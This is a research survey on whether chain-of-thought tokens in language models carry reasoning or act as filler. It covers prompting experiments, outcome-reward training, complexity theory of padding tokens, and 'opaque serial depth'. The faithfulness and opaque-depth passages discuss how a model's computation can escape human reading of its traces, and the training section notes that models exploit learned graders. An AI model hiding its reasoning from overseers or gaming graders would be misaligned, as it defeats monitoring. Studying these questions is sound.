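# Do Chain-of-Thought Tokens Carry Reasoning or Act as Filler?

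## What intermediate tokens are and what is disputed about them

Intermediate tokens are the text that a large language model writes between receiving a question and giving its final answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, a reasoning trace or a trace. The last name leaves open whether the text is reasoning, as some researchers think it should. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) object to any name that likens the text to human thought.

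Researchers agree that models often answer multi-step questions more accurately when they write a trace first, but they disagree about why. In some experiments, accuracy stays high or even rises when the trace is unrelated to the question or consists of filler, such as a row of dots. In others, the gain disappears unless the trace addresses the question.

### Tokens and forward passes

A language model reads and writes text in tokens. A token is a word, a piece of a longer word, a punctuation mark or a short number. To produce one, the model runs its whole input through a neural network with a fixed number of layers, each of which works on the output of the layer before it. One such run is a forward pass. At the end of the pass the network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one, attaches it to the end of the input and runs the network again on the longer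 text. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write this as a recursion. If S₀ is the user's question, M(S) is the token that one pass yields on input S, and ⊕ means "append", then

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ).

The number of layers is fixed, so one pass can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence. One pass can affect the next only through the tokens. In practice, the software caches internal values from earlier passes to save time, but the network could recompute them all from the tokens, so the cache adds no information. Levy and colleagues compare this to a person working on a problem on a whiteboard. The person's memory resets every ten seconds, and before each reset the person may add one word to the board. The person would write down partial results, but might also do several sums mentally and write only the last, or use private abbreviations, so an onlooker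 could misread the board.

An extra token also lets the network do slightly more computation, whatever the token is. The network computes internal values at every position in its input, and later positions can use them. A row of dots could therefore help in principle.

### How models came to write traces

The practice is older than the phrase "chain of thought". *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), a survey, mentions earlier work by Nye and colleagues, who had models write out intermediate computations on "scratchpads", mainly for tasks involving programs. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, then showed that a large model would write such steps without further training if eight problems with worked solutions were placed before the question. In one of these problems, a man has five tennis balls and buys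 two cans of three, and the solution works out that the cans hold six balls and that 5 + 6 = 11 before giving the answer. Their illustration then asks how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples showed no working, but wrote out 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9 when they did. At that time the gain appeared only in models of roughly 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical traces and scored lower than they did without them.

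Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the examples. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question and let the model write a trace. They then gave the model the question and the trace, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is". With OpenAI's text-davinci-002, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Accuracy hardly changed on two sets of easy arithmetic problems and fell from 68.8% to 64.6% on a commonsense test.

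Since 2024, starting with OpenAI's o1, developers have trained models to write long traces unprompted. They do this largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. DeepSeek published its training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). During training, its experimental model R1-Zero writes 16 attempts at each question, each with a trace and an answer. A program rewards an attempt for a correct answer and for putting the trace and the answer inside the prescribed tags. Each attempt's score is its reward minus the mean reward of the 16 attempts, divided by the standard deviation of their rewards.

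Suppose the question is (3 + 4) × 5, all 16 attempts use the tags properly, and four of them end in 35. With one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt then gets a normalized score of about +1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. Training raises the probability of all the text in the right attempts, including the trace. An attempt that contains "3 + 4 = 8" but still ends in 35 gets the same +1.7 as one with no errors.

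During this training, R1-Zero's accuracy on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek did not use a second neural network to grade the answers or the steps, because models in large-scale training learn to exploit such graders. Training for the released model, R1, adds a reward for the share of words in the trace that belong to the target language, and a safety reward that covers both the trace and the answer. Neither reward depends on whether one step follows from another.

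Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, find that the published recipe for Kimi K1.5 also relies on outcome rewards. Methods for rewarding individual steps exist, but neither recipe uses them. It is harder to establish what the leading American developers reward, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not show users the raw traces of their production models.

Rewarding right answers may still indirectly favour sound steps, because sound steps lead to right answers more often than unsound ones do. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2026) defends this view, using a measure of success that covers the intermediate steps as well as the final answer. Kambhampati and colleagues reply, in effect, that this indirect tendency does not guarantee sound steps.

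### Six kinds of intermediate text

Most experiments on this question change the trace and measure the effect on accuracy. The problem (3 + 4) × 5, whose answer is 35, is small enough to show the main variants of the trace in full.

| Condition | Text between question and answer | What it keeps of a correct trace |
|---|---|---|
| No trace | (nothing) | Nothing |
| Dots | . . . . . . . . . . . . | Length |
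| Swapped trace | 6 − 2 = 4. 4 × 9 = 36. | Length and form |
| Shuffled trace | = 7 × . 35 3 = 5 . + 7 4 | Length and the right words and numbers |
| One wrong step | 3 + 4 = 8. 8 × 5 = 40. | Everything except one correct result and what depends on it |
| Correct trace | 3 + 4 = 7. 7 × 5 = 35. | Everything |

Dots are the simplest kind of filler. They carry no information about the problem, so if a model answers more accurately with dots than with no trace, the extra tokens themselves must be responsible. In 2022, Wei and colleagues prompted models to write one dot for each character in the equation needed to solve the problem, and accuracy was about the same as with no trace.

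For a swapped trace, the experimenter takes a well-formed solution to another problem, here (6 − 2) × 9, and pairs it with this problem's question and correct answer, 35. If it works better than dots, the form of a solution helps even when the content is irrelevant. The wrong step tests whether the model depends on the trace's content. A model that relies on the written 8 will answer 40, while one that computes the sum separately may still answer 35. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues made this kind of change to models' own traces and found that the error often didn't change the answer.

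The shuffled trace keeps the words of a solution but not their order. In *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, Wang and Wei (2026) had one model write a trace, then gave it, intact or altered, to a model that had to answer from it. For one pairing of models, accuracy across 1,500 multiple-choice questions was 49.9% with no trace, 69.6% with all the trace's words in random order, and 84.2% with the trace intact. A shuffled trace could still contain the answer, as 35 is in the table, so Wang and Wei also deleted the sentences that state the answer from intact and sentence-shuffled traces. Accuracy changed by at most half a percentage point.

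Experimenters can introduce these texts in several ways, and the choice matters a good deal. They can put them in a prompt's worked examples, train a model to write them, or give a model a finished trace and make it answer at once. Puduppully and colleagues trained small models from scratch on iGSM, a synthetic set of grade-school problems, and scrambled part or all of the training traces. Models trained on wholly scrambled traces answered 66.6% of test problems, against 87.6% for models trained without traces. Complete scrambling therefore did harm in this experiment, whereas in Wang and Wei's it left almost 20 points of the gain in place. The models and tasks differ in many respects, but one clear difference is that Wang and Wei's models only had to read the scrambled text, while the iGSM models had to write it.

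### Three accounts of why the tokens help

One account is that the tokens carry the results of steps from one pass to the next. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (Wang and Reid, 2026) calls this the semantic-trace hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the trace states facts, operations and intermediate values, which the model uses to produce the answer. In the small example, one pass computes 3 + 4 and writes 7, and a later pass reads the 7 and only has to multiply.

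Levy and colleagues hold a version of this account that requires less of the text. They treat the tokens as the state of a computation, like the state of a program, which contains whatever the next pass needs to continue. The state has to mean something to the model, but it need not mean the same thing to an English reader. Evidence that a trace reads as nonsense would therefore count against the semantic-trace hypothesis as Wang and Reid word it, but not necessarily against this version.

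Wang and Reid compare it with a rival, the forward-pass-computation hypothesis, which holds that extra tokens help mainly by giving the model more serial computation (steps that must wait for earlier results) before it commits to an answer. The tokens could be the model's own steps or text from outside. A strong form of this hypothesis predicts that dots will do nearly as well as a correct trace of the same length. That prediction depends on whether dots can add serial computation or only more room for parallel steps.

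Kambhampati and colleagues look to training instead. They suggest that what matters is "perhaps a consistent pattern in the training data for the model to fit itself". Their group's evidence comes largely from small models that learned to solve mazes from swapped traces, a study that Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, subtitled "The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Reasonless Intermediate Tokens". In this view a trace is an addition to the prompt that the model has learned to write for itself. If T is the task and PA the added text, the claim is that for some PA

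P(the model solves T, given T + PA) > P(the model solves T, given T alone).

The inequality can hold even if a person cannot make sense of PA or see how it relates to T. Kambhampati and colleagues call the idea speculative. As it stands, it describes the gain more than it explains it, because it does not specify which additions will work or why.

All three accounts can be partly true, even of a single answer. A model may write 7 and read it back, it may benefit from the additional passes, and it may do both more reliably because its training data always laid solutions out in that order. How much each contributes may also depend on the problem's difficulty. A large model can probably solve a problem like (3 + 4) × 5 within one pass, so it wouldn't need to write the 7. In iGSM, models trained on swapped traces solved nearly every problem with up to four operations but only a fifth of those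 with fifteen. Experiments can more easily rule out any one account as the full explanation than measure how much each contributes, and Wang and Reid conclude from their results that neither of the two hypotheses they name is sufficient alone.

### Four questions that need separate answers

Much of the disagreement comes from treating four questions as one: whether the text raises accuracy, whether it is about the specific problem being solved, whether it is a valid derivation of the answer, and whether it is a faithful account of how the model reached that answer.

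The usefulness of intermediate tokens is measured against a no-trace baseline, which is the same model trained or asked to give the answer directly. In Puduppully and colleagues' experiments, this baseline was 87.6% accurate on problems of the difficulty the models had trained on. Correct traces raised accuracy to 100%. Models with swapped traces, which wrote only traces that belonged to other problems, were 81.7% accurate.

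A trace is instance-aligned if it is about the problem being solved, even if some of its steps are wrong. For a problem that requires adding 3 and 4, "3 + 4 = 8" is instance-aligned despite being wrong, while "6 − 2 = 4" is not, because it is true but unrelated to the problem.

Validity is stricter because every step has to be a correct derivation step for the given problem. In 2022, Wei and colleagues checked by hand 50 traces that had led one model to a right answer on GSM8K, and found that 48 were logically and mathematically correct. The program that generates iGSM problems records which quantities depend on which, so a second program can check thousands of traces. The second program tests whether a trace defines each name before using it, whether each step reads the right quantities, whether the arithmetic is right, and whether the trace ends at the quantity in the question. In one problem,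 the number of manatees in a marsh and the number of salivary glands in each manatee are both 21. A trace that uses the number of manatees where it should use the number of glands gets the right total but fails the check. The check ignores which operation combines two quantities, so a trace can pass and still end in a wrong answer.

By this test, models trained only on valid traces almost always wrote valid traces when they answered correctly, as long as the problems were no harder than those in training. Of 4,047 correct answers to problems with 15 operations, 20 had invalid traces. Invalid traces were much more common on problems longer than any in the training data. With 23 operations, 750 of 2,376 correct answers (31.6%) had invalid traces, and in just over half of these the checker found the error only by comparing the trace with the problem.

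A trace is faithful if it reports the factors and computation that produced the answer. Checking the text against the problem cannot settle whether a trace is faithful, because that depends on what happened inside the model. Puduppully and colleagues state that they did not measure faithfulness. If a model arrives at 35 in its first pass and then writes out "3 + 4 = 7. 7 × 5 = 35." before answering, the trace is about the problem and valid. However, it is not useful, because the answer would have been the same without it, and it is not faithful, because the answer did not come from those steps.

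The opposite is also possible, where a program needs its trace but the trace is wrong as written. Levy and colleagues use the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 and in which a fixed formula gives each number from all the earlier ones. A program that computes one number per cycle has to write each result down for the next cycle to use. If the program adds 10 to everything it writes and subtracts 10 from everything it reads, it writes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, then subtracts 10 from the last number and reports 42. The program needs every number in that trace, but as a list of Catalan numbers every one of them is wrong. Even without the added 10, a reader who sees 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14, all of which go into computing 42, cannot tell from them what formula the program used.

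## What extra tokens let a transformer compute, in theory

Filler dots let a transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, do more parallel computation but no more serial computation. Writing out intermediate results can let it do more of both. The difference comes from how information moves through the network.

Within one pass, information only moves up, one layer at a time, to the same position in the text or a later one. In a network of 50 layers, no chain of dependent steps can run through more than 50 layers, however long the text is. Dots at the end of the text give each layer more positions to work on at once, but they don't raise that limit.

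When a model writes a token, the last layer's output at one position becomes the first layer's input at the next, so a result that took 50 layers to compute can feed into another 50 layers of computation. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, describe this as resetting the result's depth to zero. A filler dot also enters the first layer, but it carries no result because the model writes the same dot whatever it has computed. Later positions can still read what the network computed at the dot's position, but only in layers above the one that computed it.

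### A search that dots can share out

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, study 3SUM, which asks whether any three items in a list add up to zero. In their version, each item is a short row of digits, and addition works column by column, keeping only the last digit of each sum, so 7 + 5 gives 2. In the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the last three items add up to 00, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both end in zero.

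A simple method is to add every pair and look for a third item that brings the sum to 00. For example, 22 and 13 make 35, and 75 brings that to 00. Four items form six pairs, and each sum can be computed independently, so six dots can take one pair each. The network adds the pair at each dot's position in one layer, looks for a matching third item in the next, and checks at the answer's position whether any dot has a match in one more. The same few layers work for a longer list if there is a dot for every pair, which means 66 dots for 12 items and 4,950 for 100. The network also has to work out which pair belongs to each dot from the dot's position, and Pfau and colleagues are not sure that standard position encodings allow this at every length.

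Without dots, the network has to do the same search using only the positions of the list itself. A layer compares positions in pairs, but a list of 100 items contains 161,700 triples. Pfau and colleagues infer that the network probably can't search long lists in one pass, though they present this as a heuristic argument, not a proof.

Even on a suitable problem, dots help only if the model has learned the parallel method. A person might instead compare only the first digits of each triple, then the second digits of the triples that pass. This saves work, but each later step depends on what an earlier one found, so the network cannot spread the steps across dots.

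### A series of swaps that dots cannot shorten

Suppose five cups stand in a row with a ball under the first. Someone swaps the cups in places 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 2 and 5, then 2 and 4. The ball moves to place 3, then 5, then 2, then 4. If the first swap had been between places 1 and 2, the ball would have ended in place 5, and the fourth swap would not have moved it. So the effect of a swap on the ball depends on all the swaps before it.

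A model that writes "3 5 2 4" needs very little computation for each token. It reads the last number it wrote and the next swap, then writes the ball's new place. The same few layers can track the ball through any number of swaps, one token at a time. A dot at the position for the fourth swap can't replace the number, because the network can use the ball's place there only after computing it in a lower layer.

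The network can take a partial shortcut by working out what the first two swaps do to all five places while it works out what the last two do. The first two move a ball from place 1 to place 5, and the last two move it from 5 to 4, so combining the results puts the ball in place 4 after two rounds instead of four. Doubling the number of swaps adds one round, so 1,024 swaps take ten rounds and about a million take 20. The rounds still have to follow one another through the layers. Nobody has found a way to handle a series of any length in a fixed number of rounds, and the standard conjecture is that no such method exists.

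Some problems that look serial can be solved in parallel. For example, the final state of a light switch depends only on its starting state and whether the number of flips is odd, so a network can count all the flips at once instead of tracking the switch through each one.

### What the theorems prove

Theorists turn these examples into general results by comparing a forward pass to a circuit of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the longest path from an input to the output, and its size is the number of gates. The theorems concern how depth and size must grow with the input length, n. A quantity is polynomial if it grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. The theorems mainly involve four classes of problem.

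| Class | What solves every problem in it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AC⁰ | Circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size, with AND, OR and NOT gates that can take any number of inputs | Does the input contain a 1? |
| TC⁰ | The same circuits with added gates that output 1 when most of their inputs are 1 | Is the number of 1s odd? |
| NC¹ | Circuits of polynomial size with at most two inputs per gate, whose depth grows with the logarithm of n | Does a series of rearrangements return five objects to their starting order? |
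| P | An ordinary computer program that runs for a polynomial number of steps | Does a system of linear equations have a solution? |

Each class contains the ones above it. Mathematicians have proved that TC⁰ is larger than AC⁰, but they have only conjectured that NC¹, or even P, is larger than TC⁰. If NC¹ were no larger than TC⁰, dots might be enough to solve the cups problem.

The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) finds that essentially all known results place models that answer immediately inside TC⁰. These results usually assume a fixed number of layers and numerical precision that grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length n. Li and colleagues prove that if the precision is also fixed, the models fall within AC⁰ and cannot tell whether a long enough input has an odd number of 1s.

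A model stays in TC⁰ when a polynomial number of dots is added to its input, because a circuit of fixed depth, with a number of gates polynomial in N, can reproduce one pass over N tokens. If n input tokens come with n³ dots, N is still polynomial in n, so the number of gates is too, and the depth does not change.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, prove the converse, that with enough blank tokens some fixed-depth transformer can solve any given problem in TC⁰. They write the problem as a logical formula, such as "there are items x, y and z that add up to zero", and assign a blank token to every choice of x, y and z, which takes n³ tokens for an input of length n. The network then evaluates the formula one level per layer. Their proof assumes an idealised form of attention, in which each position attends only to the highest-scoring positions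 and weights them equally. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) extends such results to other types of attention and network widths, provided the network has enough memory at each position to tell positions apart.

These results leave open whether the blank tokens were needed. London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, give the first proof that they can be. They call filler tokens "pause tokens" and study models with fixed precision and a width that grows with the logarithm of the input length n. With a polynomial number of pause tokens, these models can compute everything in AC⁰, but without them they can compute only part of it. This is because a model without pause tokens has only n positions and can compute no more than a circuit whose size is a fixed power of n, while some problems in AC⁰ need larger circuits.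 Pause tokens provide enough positions for each gate and connection in the circuit to have its own, and two transformer layers then compute one layer of gates.

The proof is limited because it allows different weights for every input length. If one procedure must generate the weights for all lengths, London and Kanade can show a gain only between models of the same fixed depth, and only with far more pause tokens. For example, the number of pause tokens could be 2 to the power (log₂ n)², which is about 10³⁰ for an input of 1,024 tokens. They could not prove a gain for models whose precision grows with the input, which are closer to the ones in the TC⁰ results, because the usual way to prove one would require solving an open problem about circuits.

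London and Kanade prove that pause tokens cannot replace layers. For any fixed depth, some deeper fixed-precision model can compute functions that models of that depth cannot, even with polynomially many pause tokens. This result does not depend on the conjecture about TC⁰.

Written tokens add much more, and Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) show in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that the gain depends on how many there are. For an input of length n, about n written tokens let a fixed-depth transformer imitate any machine that has a fixed number of states and reads its input once, which covers the ball and cups. With about n² tokens, it can determine whether a network of one-way links has a route between two points. With a polynomial number, transformers solve exactly the problems in P. The proof uses each token to record one step of a Turing machine, the standard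 mathematical model of a computer. It again assumes idealised attention. It also assumes that each position reads only the positions before it, and that the step that rescales values between layers is slightly more flexible than usual.

Li and colleagues reach a similar result with fixed precision. They show that a model can simulate any circuit with T gates by writing T tokens, since it can write one gate's output per token. Because they allow different weights for each input length, their models can solve any problem in P/poly with a polynomial number of tokens. P/poly is the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve, and it contains P.

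They also explain why a very short trace adds little. Ten yes-or-no tokens can form only 1,024 different traces. A circuit can check all of them in parallel and keep the one whose every token matches what the model would write. A trace whose length grows only with the logarithm of n therefore leaves their fixed-precision models inside AC⁰.

In all the proofs about written tokens, the tokens depend on the problem. Text that is the same for every problem adds positions but no results, so it can do no more than padding. This counts against the strong form of the forward-pass-computation hypothesis, at least for long serial problems, but it does not show that the text has to read as an explanation. The trace in Li and colleagues' proof is a row of 0s and 1s, which fits the account of tokens as the state of a computation. The theorems are also less decisive about a model that writes a solution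 to a different problem, because its choice of words could still depend on the question it was asked.

### Opaque serial depth

Classes such as TC⁰ do not distinguish a model with 30 layers from one with 100, since both numbers are fixed. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a number for a particular model. They break its computation into operations on at most two numbers and mark the points where a person could read an intermediate result. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path that passes through none of those points. Since many circuits can compute the same function f, they define depth by the shallowest one:

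Depth(f) = min over circuits C of (max over paths P in C of the length of P),

where C ranges over circuits whose size is polynomial in the number of the model's parameters. In an ordinary language model the readable points are the tokens, so the opaque serial depth is the depth of one forward pass.

Their small example is a network with one input, two layers of four units each, and one output. The first layer multiplies the input by its weights and applies a simple function to each product, for a depth of 2. Each unit in the second layer multiplies its four inputs by weights, adds the products and applies the function again. Adding four numbers takes two operations in sequence, because the network can add two pairs at the same time and then add their sums, so this layer has a depth of 4. The output multiplies and adds in the same way, for a depth of 3, which brings the total to 9.

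Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that Google's Gemma 3 models have depths of at most 4,490 for the smallest and 11,662 for the largest. These are upper bounds, because a shallower circuit might compute the same thing. Most of the depth comes from adding up long rows of products, so the figures are not counts of reasoning steps. The bound for the largest model is 11,322 + 20 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens. Doubling the length of the text with dots therefore raises the bound by only 20 operations.

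Written tokens are the only way around the depth limit in a standard transformer, but other designs can add serial depth without any text. A model could pass its internal values, instead of a token, from the end of one pass to the start of the next. Nobody could read those values as ordinary text, so the opaque depth would be multiplied by the number of passes. For a model like the largest Gemma 3, 100 passes would bring it to about 1.2 million. A model could also run the same block of layers several times before writing anything. Merrill and Sabharwal's 2025 paper shows that, with padding, such a model can solve the route-finding problem with a number of repeats that grows only with the logarithm of n. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that these looped models can match any deterministic computation that a trace performs in the same number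 of steps.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, tighten the definition of a readable point. They count a model's tokens as readable if the model first learned to produce them from material that people can understand, even if later training has garbled its traces. By this measure, no openly released model that writes traces has a depth above 17,000, and depth has grown slowly in recent years. They also report that OpenAI's chief scientist said the depth of its frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. These figures give an upper limit on the serial work a model could do between tokens, but do not measure how much it does.

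### From theorems to trained models

The theorems describe inputs that grow without limit, while a real model has a fixed number of layers and often works on short problems. Tracking a ball through eight swaps takes three rounds of combining the swaps in pairs. A model with dozens of layers may well be able to do that in one pass, and perhaps a five-step school word problem too. If writing out the steps of such a problem improves accuracy, that is not evidence that the model lacked the depth to solve it without them.

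Li and colleagues suggest that their theory explains why replacing the chain of thought with dots worked no better than omitting it in Wei and colleagues' 2022 tests. That result is consistent with the theory but doesn't follow from it, because the test problems were short and dots could have helped with any part of the work that the model could do in parallel.

The theorems also concern which weights could exist, not whether training will find them. Li and colleagues trained small transformers to combine long series of rearrangements of five objects. Some models wrote the partial results as tokens and read them back. Others had to predict the same partial results at the input positions during training, but never received them as tokens. The models that wrote them did well even with few layers. The others mostly scored around 20%, which is chance for five possible answers. Since both groups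 learned from the same partial results, the advantage of writing cannot come only from richer training data. The low scores alone do not prove that those networks were too shallow, because training might have missed weights that would have worked.

Modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, is in TC⁰, so the theory does not require written steps for it. Shallow models given only the training targets handled it at moderate lengths. Writing the running total still raised accuracy substantially on long inputs, so written steps can make a problem easier to learn even when a parallel solution exists.

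Dots seem harder to learn to use. In experiments by Pfau and colleagues and by London and Kanade, small models learned to use them only when the training data also showed how to split the problem into parallel parts. Ordinary worked solutions seldom show this, because people tend to choose each step based on the one before.

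## Changing the worked examples in the prompt

In the first experiments on why traces help, researchers left the model unchanged and corrupted the traces in the prompt's worked examples, then counted how many new questions the model still answered correctly. Some badly corrupted examples worked nearly as well as sound ones, which led some researchers to conclude that sound reasoning was not the main reason traces helped.

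### Dots, equations and late traces

In 2022, Wei and colleagues ran three tests to rule out simpler explanations of their results. One was the test with dots in place of a trace. Another replaced the trace with a bare equation, which should be enough if the model only needed to write down the calculation. The third put the trace after the answer, too late to affect it, which should work just as well if the examples only helped the model recall useful knowledge.

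The table gives accuracy for LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters. MAWPS is a set of mostly easier word problems. The coin task is a yes-or-no question about whether a coin is still heads up after several people each flip it or leave it alone, so guessing scores about 50%.

| What the examples show | GSM8K | MAWPS | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5% | 43.2% | 49.0% |
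| Dots, then answer | 6.4% | 41.3% | 50.7% |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4% | 50.1% | not tested |
| Answer, then trace | 6.1% | 43.6% | 50.2% |
| Trace, then answer | 14.3% | 57.9% | 99.6% |

Examples with only equations helped on the easier problems but not on GSM8K, where the hard part is often working out what to calculate. In one problem, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a ping-pong game and 25% more in the next 20. When the examples showed only equations, LaMDA wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25 = 6, which takes a quarter of the minutes instead of the points and also gets the arithmetic wrong. When the examples had full traces, it correctly calculated that Mike scored 5 points in the second period and 9 in total.

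LaMDA copied the format of the examples and wrote the dots and equations itself, so these tests changed its trace as well as its prompt. They suggest that the content of the trace matters. They are weaker evidence about what dots could do, because nobody had trained LaMDA to use them.

### Invalid examples that still work

Later in 2022, Wang, Min and colleagues used worked examples that looked like ordinary solutions but contained wrong reasoning (*Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*). They tested OpenAI's text-davinci-002 on 800 GSM8K problems and 125 questions that each require several facts.

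In one example, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, they eat 35, and the question is how many are left. A valid trace adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid trace calculates that the sister has 42 − 32 = 10 more chocolates than Leah, adds 35 to get 45, and subtracts 6 to get 39. It reaches the right answer even though the 6 is neither given nor derived and none of the steps helps answer the question.

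On GSM8K, the model scored 15.4% when the examples gave only answers, 48.5% when they included valid reasoning traces, and 39.5% when the traces were invalid. The invalid traces therefore kept 24.1 of the 33.1 points gained over answers alone, or about 73%. Wang and colleagues report that over 80% of the performance was kept because they compare total accuracy.

They then looked for what the invalid traces still had in common with sound ones, and defined two properties:

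- A trace has **relevance** if it draws on the question. It uses the question's own numbers, is about the same people and things, and tries to reach what the question asks for.
- A trace has **coherence** if its steps come in a possible order, so that no step depends on a later one. "32 + 42 = 74" can't come before the trace has introduced 32 and 42.

The invalid trace about Leah has both properties. To test each one, Wang and colleagues removed one property at a time from the sound examples. The last column of the table below gives the share of necessary intermediate numbers, such as the 74, that appeared in the model's own traces for the new problems.

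| Trace in the examples | Version for Leah's chocolates | Accuracy on GSM8K | Intermediate numbers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 32 + 42 = 74 in total; 74 − 35 = 39 left | 48.5% | 43.9% |
| Invalid | 42 − 32 = 10 more; 10 + 35 = 45; 45 − 6 = 39 left | 39.5% | 39.8% |
| Not coherent | They eat 32 + 42 = 74 and have 32 left; Leah began with 74 − 35 = 39 | 23.1% | 25.2% |
| Not relevant | Patricia's hair must be 19 + 31 = 50 inches long; 50 − 29 = 21 more to grow | 11.0% | 9.6% |

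Irrelevant examples did more harm than invalid ones, and left the model less accurate than it was with no traces. However, the irrelevant version of the Leah example also changed the final answer to 21, which is wrong, so neither the trace nor the answer matched the question. When Wang and colleagues put Leah's numbers into the story about Patricia's hair and kept the answer 39, accuracy was 32.8%.

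### Shuffling questions, traces and answers

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models*, shuffled the questions, the traces or the answers among ordinary examples, so that the shuffled part no longer matched the other two. Accuracy with text-davinci-002 was as follows.

| Part shuffled | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 91.7% |
| Questions | 73.8% |
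| Traces | 43.8% |
| Answers | 17.0% |

The score with intact examples is the same as the score reported for MultiArith. On that benchmark, the model scored 33.8% when the examples had answers but no traces. If the shuffling test also used MultiArith, the model kept only about ten points of the gain from traces when they were shuffled, and it scored lower with shuffled answers than with no traces.

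Shuffling the questions keeps each trace with its own answer, so the examples still show the model how to take an answer from a trace. Shuffling the traces or the answers breaks that connection. With shuffled answers, each example shows a sound solution followed by a number from another problem. A model that copies this pattern could solve the new problem in its trace and then report some other number. Accuracy figures alone don't measure how often this happened.

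Zhang and colleagues print one case of a model copying a mismatch. In the example, Wendy baked 33 pastries and took 24 home, and the question is how many she sold. The trace contains an unsolved equation, and the answer given is 29 instead of 9. The next question is how long it will take to cook the remaining 8 of 13 potatoes at 6 minutes each. The model wrote another unfinished calculation, with the wrong numbers of potatoes, and answered 72 minutes instead of 48.

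Wang and colleagues' invalid examples may have hurt performance so little because the trace was still linked to the answer. Their trace about Leah makes no sense as a solution, but its last line gives 39, the same number as the answer.

### Harder tasks and longer examples

Some critics thought the results on invalid reasoning came from too few tasks, and that those tasks were too easy. Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues therefore repeated the test in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks on which earlier models had scored no better than the average human rater. They used Codex, an OpenAI model trained heavily on code, with three examples for each task. One task is to find the value of "not (not not True)". In the invalid example, the reasoning is that English does not allow multiple negatives, so "not not True" means "not True". A similar step then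 gives False, which is the correct answer.

On average, Codex did best with valid examples, nearly as well with invalid ones, and worst with answers alone, although the order varied by task. Schaeffer and colleagues also found errors in the published examples for at least three of the tasks, though other researchers had used those examples as valid ones. One example changes −41 to −61 halfway through, then gives −61 × −3 as 123, which is the right result for −41.

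Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Reasoning Step Length on Large Language Models*, argued that the length of a trace matters more than its correctness. They had GPT-4 lengthen the traces in the examples with up to five kinds of step: explaining words, restating the question, summing up progress, checking the answer and writing an equation. GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 64.7% to 70.1% with handwritten examples and from 65.8% to 78.8% with automatically generated ones. When they shortened the example traces by merging sentences, accuracy fell to about the level with no examples.

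These additions change more than length. A model that copies the habit of checking its answer may catch a mistake, and one that writes an equation may record a result it needs later. In 2026, researchers studied length again by comparing models' own traces.

Jin and colleagues' evidence on accuracy is also limited. They put one error in each example, and in arithmetic the errors made little difference. But one of these examples has "10 + 8 = 48" followed by the correct "10 + 38 = 48", so the model could easily have ignored the error. In tasks like the coin flips, one error often disrupted the whole trace. A stronger test changed the numbers in the example questions and traces so that the two no longer matched, and accuracy on GSM8K fell only from 64.7% to 62.1%.

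### What the model writes after a corrupted example

A worked example influences the trace that the model writes for the new question, and that trace may then influence the answer. If the model sees an invalid example but still writes a valid trace, we can't tell from its correct answer whether an invalid trace would have worked.

Wang and colleagues checked for this by reading the traces that text-davinci-002 wrote. The traces it wrote after invalid examples looked much like those it wrote after valid ones. The model reached almost all of its correct answers through valid steps, and when it went wrong, it made the same kinds of mistake as it did after valid examples. So it had not learned to reason badly from the invalid examples, and the 39.5% score came mostly from valid traces.

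Some of the other corruptions did carry over into the model's own traces. Wang and colleagues read 20 traces written after irrelevant examples and found that 15 were irrelevant too, often about stock subjects such as cats and dogs or passengers on buses. When they put the wording of the examples in an impossible order, 14 of 20 traces had the same flaw. Accuracy was low in both cases. Across the four conditions in the table, accuracy fell as the model wrote down a smaller share of the necessary intermediate numbers.

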